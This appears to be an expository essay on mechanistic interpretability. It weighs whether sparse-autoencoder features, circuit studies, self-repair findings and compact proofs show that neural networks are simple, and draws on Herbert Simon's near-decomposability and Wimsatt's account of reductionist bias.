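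Scores based on the text that activates a feature can make the feature look more complicated than it is, as well as simpler. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a score based on how the model's output changes when researchers intervene on a feature. By this measure, some features that the usual scores had missed have good explanations. For example, a feature might be active in a confusing variety of texts but always make the same kind of word more likely.

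### Why a sample of features is not a sample of the network

Suppose that researchers drew features from a dictionary entirely at random and found that every one was simple. They would have learned about the dictionary. An autoencoder splits each activation into three parts:

activation = sum of active features + a constant + error

The error is whatever the dictionary does not capture, so a random sample of the dictionary's features can never include it. A larger sample doesn't help, just as a pollster who calls only landlines can't reach people without one by making more calls.

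The autoencoder's sparsity penalty makes the omission systematic, because it discourages the autoencoder from including structure that would need hundreds of small contributions at once. The autoencoder is therefore more likely to leave out anything the network does in this diffuse way.

Most features in a large dictionary may also be inactive. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features stayed inactive, respectively, which left about 12 million active features in the largest dictionary. Researchers usually drop inactive features before choosing a sample to study, which is sensible because there are no activations to examine. But a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably count as inactive, so the remaining features over-represent what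 is common in the text.

How often a topic appears in the list depends on how finely the autoencoder divides it. The 2023 team trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same network. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. One of the dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. A random draw is as likely to pick any one of these as it is to pick a feature that is the only one of its kind, so a "share of interpretable features" depends partly on how the autoencoder divides topics.

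The text used to train autoencoders also affects which features they find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on how models refuse harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on the general text that models first learn from usually had no good features for refusal, while those trained on conversations did. A sample of features from the first group would have suggested that the model has no mechanism for refusal, even though it does refuse. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their autoencoders on activations from one point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so even a perfect survey of those features would leave the other layers unexamined.

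### What autoencoders leave out

The size of the remainder depends on the measure. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. But variance doesn't measure how much each difference between activations affects the network's output, and some differences may have no effect while others have a large one.

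A better test is to replace the real activations with the autoencoder's version, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE output − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If setting the activations to zero raises the loss by 2 nats and replacing them with the autoencoder's output raises it by 0.2, the autoencoder recovers 90% of the loss. Marks and colleagues published percentages like this for their Pythia-70M autoencoders, and the table gives three of them.

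| Activations replaced | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 95% | 0.01 |
| MLP output, layer 5 | 96% | 97% | 0.15 |
| Residual stream, layer 2 | 96% | 94% | 0.55 |

The autoencoder that explained the least variance raised the loss the least. The one for the residual stream looks excellent on both variance explained and loss recovered, but it raises the loss by 0.55 nats, which typically cuts the probability of the correct next token by about 42%. Its loss recovered is high because zeroing the whole stream adds something like 9 nats, and nearly any approximation looks good compared with that. The 300 KB manual in the Alignment Forum comment also leaves a gap of half a nat, and the same doubt applies to it.

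The figures for GPT-4 can seem even further apart. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. However, loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. By the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has a loss only about 12% higher. The dictionary therefore captured most of what GPT-4 does as measured by loss, even though the drop in performance was equivalent to losing 90% of the computing power used in training.

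The fit also depends on the range of text the autoencoder has to cover. Sharkey and colleagues report that substituting autoencoder output in GPT-2 small reduced performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on text for the specific task and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text. This weakens the case for extending local results to the whole model, because a dictionary can be fairly accurate on one narrow task with a few features, but the same kind of dictionary loses much of that accuracy when it has to cover all the text the model processes.

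Larger dictionaries shrink the remainder, but they need many more features to do it. The 4,096 features of the one-layer model recovered 79% of what the MLP block contributes to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 features, with a weaker penalty on activity, recovered 94.5%. The dictionary was 32 times larger, and the remainder was about four times smaller. The team expected each further gain to need more features than the last. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this approach, taken to its limit, ends with one feature for every example in the data. The result would be much like the lookup table of random numbers.

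### The dark matter

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this error, which they called "dark matter", and found that much of it isn't random, so it may contain information about the network. A linear formula could predict about half of the error itself and more than 90% of its size from the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore not extracted all the linear structure in those activations.

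The predictable half may consist largely of features the dictionary had no room for. In that case, better autoencoders would find more features of the same kind, which would support the view that simplicity is widespread. The other half is harder to reconcile with that view. Engels and colleagues found that it contained fewer undiscovered features than the predictable half, and that a new autoencoder trained on it did worse. It still caused roughly its proportional share of the increase in loss. Larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones, so increasing size alone may not eliminate the other half.

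This does not show that the network does something complicated there. Some of the unpredictable error may come from the autoencoder's mistakes in estimating which features are active. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that current methods may systematically miss some structured part of what models represent. They also see reason for hope, because researchers can investigate error that has a pattern.

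Features that are active nearly all the time are another awkward case. Many dictionaries contain some, even though training penalises them, and researchers had suspected that they were defects. In 2025, Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions that these features occupy and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Few new dense features appeared, which suggests that the dense activity belongs to the network and that not everything in the network is sparse. Some of the features had roles that a person could describe, such as tracking the position in a text or adjusting how confident the next prediction should be, so a dense feature can still be fairly simple.

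AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a large model needs much of its complexity for unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. On this view, a short explanation captures the general patterns but omits those cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. This is plausible and would explain why the last few per cent of performance are so hard to capture, but none of the error measurements above establishes it. Engels and colleagues showed that the error is concentrated in particular passages, but those passages needn't be the rare or important ones.

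Circuits made of autoencoder features leave out whatever the autoencoder missed. Marks and colleagues add error nodes, which are extra components that carry this remainder. With these nodes, about 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many features it had. Removing those for attention and MLP blocks did less harm. An important part of the computation therefore passed through components that nobody can interpret.

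The circuits that people read were smaller still. To keep the number of features manageable, Marks and colleagues set the size threshold so that their main example for Pythia-70M had 86 components. The matching circuit for Gemma-2-2B had 223. Both circuits appear to track, in a sensible way, whether the subject is singular or plural. Each has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

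### A quarter of the prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted something closer to a survey of behaviours. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a replacement model in which 30 million features substitute for the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then pruned the graph, grouped related features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by suppressing features in the original model.

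The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to pin down, and it doesn't come from a random sample, since researchers chose which prompts to try. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". Few papers report a failure rate, so even a rough one is valuable.

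A failure can mean that the method missed the mechanism or that the model had none. Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet, with features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", already active. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they looked at. In the others, either their dictionary lacked features for the words or the model was writing the line without planning its ending. Either kind of failure could also account for the three quarters of the prompts that remain unexplained.

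The explained quarter isn't uniformly simple either. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt studied had several such paths working in parallel. The paper reports that its most consistent finding was the "massive complexity underlying the model's responses" even in fairly simple contexts. Its diagrams heavily simplify graphs that are already incomplete. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

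Lindsey and colleagues did find some machinery that is shared very widely. Features that help Haiku add numbers in an arithmetic problem are also active in quite different texts where a sum is needed, and some features represent the same idea in several languages. If such sharing is common, a full account of the model could be much shorter than separate accounts of each behaviour, but the evidence of sharing comes from the same hand-picked cases.

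### What partial coverage can establish

A quarter is a useful number for seeing how little partial coverage proves by itself. Let c be the share of cases that researchers have explained and s the share of those that turned out to be simple. The unexplained cases might all be complex or all be simple, so the true share of simple cases is

at least c × s, and at most c × s + (1 − c)

If an analysis explains 25% of cases and all of those are simple, the true share of simple cases lies anywhere between 25% and 100%. If only 80% of the explained cases are simple, the range is 20% to 95%. The range is always as wide as the unexplained share, which is 75 percentage points here, and analysing more examples narrows it only if that increases the share explained. Economists use limits like these when some people don't answer a survey. The limits are wide because they require no assumptions about the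 people who didn't answer.

Narrowing them takes an assumption about why cases go unexplained. The most useful number would be the method's success rate on cases that really are simple. Suppose for the sake of argument that the method never succeeds on a complex case. Then

share of simple cases = coverage ÷ success rate on simple cases

and a coverage of 25% means very different things depending on how good the method is.

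| Success rate on simple cases | Implied share of all cases that are simple |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 25% |

The better an interpretability method is at finding simple mechanisms, the more its failures count as evidence of complexity. If a weak method fails three times out of four, those failures are very weak evidence. Researchers could estimate how often a method finds simple mechanisms by running it on networks built to contain them, like the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used. The rate might well be lower on trained networks, where a simple mechanism could take a form that nobody has thought of.

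### What sixty random draws can establish

Random sampling can do much better than this with surprisingly few cases. Suppose that exceptions to simplicity make up 5% of some list. The chance of drawing 60 items at random and meeting no exception is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

If 60 random draws turn up no exception, exceptions probably make up less than 5% of the list, at the usual 95% level of confidence. When no exception turns up, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, so it falls to 1% for 300 draws. A single exception among 60 draws raises the limit to about 8%. These limits are about the same whether the list has 12,000 features or 12 million.

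Sixty published circuits can't replace sixty random draws, because the calculation requires every item on the list to have the same chance of selection. It also assumes that the judges recognise every exception they see. If they would miss half of them, as could easily happen when they look only at a feature's strongest activations, 60 draws with no exceptions found put the upper limit on the share of exceptions at about 10%.

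A random sample of a dictionary's features also supports conclusions only about the features in that dictionary. For example, a dictionary might account for 80% of a model's performance, and a random sample weighted by each feature's contribution might show that simple features supply at least 95% of that 80%. Simple features would then account for at least 76% of the model's performance (0.95 × 0.80), but the sample would give no information about the 20% that the dictionary missed. The weighting is needed because a few features may account for most of the performance, so the share of features that are simple can't be multiplied by the share of performance that the dictionary explains.

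Nobody has come close to finding a simple explanation for every unit in a random sample of 60. In GPT-2 XL, 60 random neurons would on average include about 0.2 with an explanation that scores 0.8 or more. Features do far better, but random ones in Pythia-70M had a mean rating of 52.8 out of 100, so many are almost certainly hard to interpret. With the methods used so far, the claim that nearly every unit has a simple explanation is false for neurons and doubtful for features. Random samples do support the weaker claim that a large share of features are simple, at least in small models.

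No comparable sample of behaviours exists yet, but there is a list to draw one from. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted a large collection of ordinary text into thousands of narrow behaviours, such as predicting the comma in a date, and extracted a circuit from Pythia-70M for each. People didn't choose the behaviours, and most of the circuits have no labels. In the two cases the paper examines closely, what had looked like one mechanism was several. To continue a numbered list, for example, the model combines features that count upwards in general with others that only recognise particular patterns, such as a 3 that follows the same word as before. Researchers could draw 60 of these behaviours at random, try to explain each one and publish the failures. This would give the first real estimate of how many of the behaviours have a simple mechanism, though only for one very small model.

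## Whether a network made of simple parts is itself simple

Even if researchers had a simple explanation for every feature in a network, with no selection and no remainder, the explanations might be too numerous or too hard to fit together for the whole to be simple. Description length makes the problem concrete:

length of the whole = sum of the lengths of the parts + length of the interactions − length of what the parts share

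The interactions are what a reader needs to know about how the parts combine, beyond what each part does alone. The last term removes anything the sum counts more than once.

### Adding up a million labels

If each feature in a dictionary of a million had a 20-word label, the labels would total 20 million words, or about 200 long books. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 33 weeks to read them all, although no single label would be difficult. At six bytes a word, the labels would take up 120 MB, which is 400 times the size of the 300 KB manual in the Alignment Forum comment but still tiny compared with a model with 200 GB of weights.

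These labels describe what each feature represents, but not how it affects the others. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. If each feature influenced only 100 others, and each influence took five words to state, describing these influences would add 500 million words, or 5,000 more books. Describing pairs might not be enough either, because neurons are non-linear and the effect of one feature on another can depend on a third.

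Sharing descriptions among related features can make the total much shorter. Suppose the million features formed 1,000 families of 1,000, such as features for the word "the" in different contexts. If each family needed a 200-word description and each member needed only two more words to distinguish it, the labels would total 2.2 million words, or 22 books. General rules save even more. One sentence can describe an attention head that copies whatever token it attends to, so there is no need for a separate sentence for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

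Overlap between two circuits makes a full account of the network much shorter only if the shared components do the same thing in both. If an attention head does unrelated jobs for two tasks, the account has to describe both jobs, and it saves only the few words needed to identify the head a second time.

### Circuits that overlap and circuits that don't recur

Li and Subramani's 2026 study is the most direct evidence on how separate circuits would fit together. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, choosing between two names (IOI), answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science questions.

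Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each unit mattered on each of 1,000 prompts per task. Both methods use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each unit separately. The top 10% of units formed the circuit for each prompt, and the units in at least half of the prompt circuits formed the circuit for the task. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and again with individual MLP neurons.

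They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| Units | Attribution method | Median consistency | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
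| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are stable from prompt to prompt but nearly interchangeable between tasks. In the two Gemma models, for example, the circuit for a single prompt contains 24 units. With EAP-IG, on average at least 20 of these are MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 such blocks. The circuits for addition and for science questions are therefore both little more than a list of the model's MLP blocks. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so nearly everything that distinguishes addition from science happens inside the units, which the list doesn't show.

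A whole network assembled from such circuits would have a short list of parts, but the overlap between circuits would be little evidence of how much description the tasks share. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general-purpose work that any task needs. If so, one description of each component would serve every task, but they haven't worked out what the MLP blocks do.

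Circuits made of neurons have the opposite problem, because they capture something specific to the task but around 96% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit are missing from the task's circuit. A description of the task's circuit would therefore leave out most of the neurons the method identifies as important on a typical prompt, and a full account might need a new section for each prompt.

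A task might have a short description even if different neurons matter for different prompts, as long as a general rule determines which ones matter. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder and found much the same pattern as for neurons. In the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating the top tenth of features for each prompt separately made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A model that followed a single short rule, such as "output the name that occurs once", would also produce this pattern if it used different features for Mary and Alice. Low consistency across prompts can therefore make a task look longer to describe than it is.

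Switching methods changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task, with heads and blocks as the units, shared only 23% of their combined units, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. The contrast between blocks and neurons appears with both methods, and also when ablation replaces activations with averages instead of zeros. However, none of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required the model to write at length or reason in several steps.

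### Self-repair

Assembling a whole from parts also requires knowing how much each part contributes. Researchers usually measure this by ablating one part at a time, and then the measurements often fail to add up. For two parts A and B, the discrepancy is

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

Two heads, A and B, might each be able to raise the right answer's logit by 3, with B active only when A is missing. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit by 3. Measured separately, each head would therefore have an effect of zero. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so checking every pair is feasible, but there are about 500,000 groups of three and 17 million groups of four.

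When researchers ablate a component of a real model, later components often change in a way that partly compensates, which is called self-repair. The backup heads in the IOI circuit were an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit and how far the logit fell when they ablated the layer. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input too.

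When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training and might otherwise have explained this compensation. In the examples they looked at closely, most other attention layers hardly changed, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to describe the interactions briefly.

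Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

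Self-repair can occur without a dedicated backup, for example when a later neuron routinely cancels part of what a head writes. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the neuron seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage. The model's final normalisation step can also cause self-repair, because it rescales the residual stream. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this step compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

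They thought that the process was too noisy to follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of just removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (untouched) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They then measured the contribution E of other units further along:

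E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a is what the unit contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ counteracts the signal all the time, and ablating the signal only makes this visible. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the units' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

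If this law held generally, it would support the composition premise, because one number could describe an interaction that would otherwise need a whole table. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so their sample isn't representative of the network. The law also fails once the signal is more than fully reversed. In models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the other units by more than the sum of the separate effects.

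Self-repair interferes less with finding circuits than with measuring their parts. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and the most important ones usually stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. The search may still misclassify components near the threshold. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for missed backups by ablating the components already known to matter and checking which others have become more important. This recovers some interactions, but a description of the whole network has to include each of them.

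### Errors that accumulate

Small errors in describing each part can also add up to large errors in describing the whole. Suppose an explanation has n steps, and each step, given the right input, is wrong on at most 1% of cases. The errors could all fall on different cases, so the whole chain could be wrong on up to n% of them. With 100 steps, it could be wrong on every case. If each step were wrong on 1% of cases and the errors were independent, all 100 steps would be right about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

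Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore require two kinds of test. One checks each step separately, and the other checks the whole chain from the input up to that step. They note that the original evidence for the modular-addition explanation came only from tests of the separate steps. That explanation passed when they applied both kinds of test, as did their own explanation of a small transformer that decides whether ten logical conditions on five variables can all be true at once. So for a small network with one task, accurate descriptions of the parts can combine into an accurate description of the whole.

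A proof is an even stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is simply that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

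Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is. This takes a lot of computation but no understanding of how the model works. Understanding should allow a shorter proof. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that a proof for this type of network only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because success on those guarantees success on related sequences with four. Their even shorter proofs also relied on how attention increases with the size of the number.

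| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Understanding the model makes the proof millions of times shorter, which is strong evidence that the explanation captures something about the entire network and not just a few inputs. But the accuracy that the proof guarantees also drops by almost 30 percentage points, although the model's actual accuracy does not change. The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to read off the model to specify its behaviour completely. From the published dimensions, I count about 8,300 weights in the model, so even the full explanation leaves roughly as many numbers unexplained as there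 are weights.

The guarantee drops because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't explain. One table of numbers controls the head's attention. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of that table, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But the table is a product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

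The real errors evidently don't combine in the worst way, since the models almost always get the answer right. A complete explanation would have to include the reason, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no reason is short enough for a person to understand. If so, a network could need a long explanation because of structureless noise, even when its main algorithm can be described in one sentence. But a loose guarantee doesn't show that a short explanation is impossible. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

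### Extending the proofs to larger models

Gross and colleagues had to construct each type of proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to get a proof from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. It reports that in 2025 Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, which generalise modular addition, and obtained tighter guarantees from proofs of the same length by using a more detailed explanation of the networks.

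The crosscoder proof tracks a limit on the error from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 and every layer added the same new error, the upper limit on the total error after ten layers would be 1,023 times the error of a single layer. Current crosscoders leave too much error for the method to give a useful guarantee for a full model, though it can give one for a single MLP layer.

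Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. To measure them, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, which could differ from token to token, and removed the rest. In the middle layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this preserved only 10% of the performance the crosscoder recovered with all its features. Most of that performance therefore depended on several features acting on the same neuron at once, and one couldn't reconstruct it from descriptions of what each feature does alone.

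They then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. With a moderate penalty, the strongest feature alone preserved 63%. The network was the same in both cases, so the length of the interaction term depends partly on how researchers divide the network. Gauderis and colleagues argue more generally that if the division is wrong, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't explain the whole. A better division, perhaps one that splits the weights instead of the activations, might reduce the interactions further. But with a stronger penalty, the crosscoder lost about half of its original accuracy in that layer.

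### Long but orderly

A defender of the composition premise can reply that a long description isn't necessarily a mess. The second edition of the *Oxford English Dictionary* fills 20 volumes and contains roughly 59 million words, about three times as many as the million feature labels contain. But its entries follow a common format, and a reader can look up "ferret" without reading the other 19 volumes.

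On this view, what matters is how much of the description one needs to answer a particular question. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token. At 20 words per label, the labels for one token would total less than 6,000 words, which a person could read in an evening. Those features could form up to 44,850 pairs, but perhaps only a few would matter. Li and Subramani likewise suggest that overlap between circuits could be a strength, with models applying the same general operations to many tasks.

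This is a good reply, but it supports the conclusion that the network's description is long and can be consulted a piece at a time, rather than that the network is simple. Consulting it this way would be enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but not to show that a model never does something, because the exception could be in any entry. Software could search all 200 books quickly, but the result would depend on the labels being accurate and complete.

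A dictionary also works because each entry means much the same whatever other entries the reader looks up. Features would need to be similarly independent, or at least to interact in ways that a short grammar could describe. It is encouraging that ablating a layer had fairly localised effects in McGrath and colleagues' examples, and that Ahmad and colleagues found a straight-line law. The 10% result for ordinary crosscoder features is discouraging. A network is orderly in this sense if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them, a property that Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

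## Philosophical standards for extending simplicity from parts to wholes

Biologists and economists also have to draw conclusions about complicated systems from the few parts they can study. Philosophers of science have worked out several standards for doing this, though each is open to dispute.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that aren't simple. Even someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction may find it hard to work out what the whole will do, so a reductionist in principle can still be a holist in practice.

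Simon argued that many complex systems are manageable because they are nearly decomposable. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their overall temperatures in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough.

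Let r(i, j) be the rate of heat flow between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Whether a system counts as nearly decomposable depends on how small ε must be.

This structure can make a description much shorter. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only through their averages, the description needs to cover only 4,500 pairs of parts and 4,950 pairs of groups, about a fiftieth as many. Repetition also shortens descriptions. Simon gives the example of a grid of 64 letters made of repeating blocks, which takes only 35 symbols to describe.

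Simon acknowledged that vanishingly few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, but thought that they were common in nature. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and combines those into larger units, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon's rough estimate is that Tempus takes 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Evolution likewise produces complex forms much faster when it can combine smaller ones that are already stable.

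The watchmaker story doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a half-trained network keeps its progress between steps, so training depends less on stable sub-units. Networks might still be nearly decomposable for some other reason.

Simon also saw that his evidence might be biased. He wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they miss whatever isn't, though he thought the first was at least half the truth. Researchers who find tidy circuits face the same question, but they can investigate it by measuring how strongly two parts of a network interact, even if they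 understand neither part.

Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's article, considered near-decomposability "a little optimistic". The connections that cut across a hierarchy are non-linear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, similarly describes the 1962 article as predating chaos theory, and notes that Simon added the mathematics of chaos to a 1996 version.

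This is a serious objection for neural networks. Suppose a neuron becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and its own module supplies 0.99. A contribution of 0.02 from another module is tiny, but it switches the neuron on. So weak connections between modules aren't enough to make a network nearly decomposable. Researchers would also have to show that the connections have weak effects, for example by cutting all of them at once and checking how the network handles ordinary text.

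### When decomposition fails

Near-decomposability is of little use to scientists who can't find the parts. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering complexity*, examine two strategies for finding them. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a component. Both strategies depend on an assumption about how the system works, which can be false.

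Research on fermentation shows how a localisation can be partly right. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without living cells. He attributed this to a single substance, which he called zymase. Zymase turned out to be about a dozen enzymes working in sequence, and some of the early steps need substances that later steps produce. Buchner's answer was a good start, but it made the system look much simpler than it was.

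Localisation can also fail altogether. Bechtel and Richardson devote a chapter to highly interconnected networks, in which each unit may do very little and the behaviour may come almost entirely from the pattern of connections. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscientists already have explanations that neither decompose the system nor localise its operations.

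Other philosophers think the strategies still work in such cases. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, rejects two challenges from Bechtel and Richardson's book: that pathways lack the required modularity, and that some of their behaviour emerges only in the whole. One reason it gives is that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to expect of a pathway. If that is right, a system can fail Simon's test and still have parts worth studying separately.

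The main lesson for circuit research is that a localisation is more convincing if the search could have failed. A program that ranks heads by importance will always return some heads. By contrast, the circuits in Li and Subramani's comparison could fail to separate the tasks, and those made of heads and blocks largely failed to do so.

### The bias of reductionist methods

Even a good strategy can produce systematic errors. In *Reductionism and its heuristics*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (2006) defends explaining wholes through their parts, but wants scientists to know the errors of their methods as they would know those of an instrument.

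One such error is to treat a whole as more like a sum of its parts than it is. Wimsatt gives four conditions that a property of a system must meet to be a mere sum:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, makes no difference.
2. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
3. Dividing the system into different groups of parts and putting it back together makes no difference.
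4. The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property.

Mass meets the conditions, but very few other properties do. Amplification in a chain of ideal amplifiers seems to, since the total is the product of the separate amplifications, whatever their order. But real amplifiers have a maximum output, so their order can matter. Suppose one device multiplies a signal by 10 but can't put out more than 5 volts, and another halves the signal. A 1-volt signal comes out of the chain at 2.5 volts if it is amplified first, but at 5 volts if it is halved first.

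Wimsatt thinks scientists have concentrated on properties that nearly meet the conditions, and have studied them in circumstances where they behave well. This makes such properties seem more fundamental than they are. Researchers also tend to start mechanistic models with simplifying assumptions of this kind and add the organisation later, so they make their boldest reductionist claims early in a research programme.

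Simplifications can determine a result without anyone noticing. Biologists who modelled natural selection between groups of organisms borrowed assumptions suited to studying genes and individuals. One of these was equivalent to assuming that groups didn't exist, so selection between groups had no significant effect in the models.

A researcher could make a similar mistake with transformers by measuring only the direct contributions of heads and MLP blocks to a logit. Those contributions are nearly additive, but the researcher would miss interactions such as self-repair.

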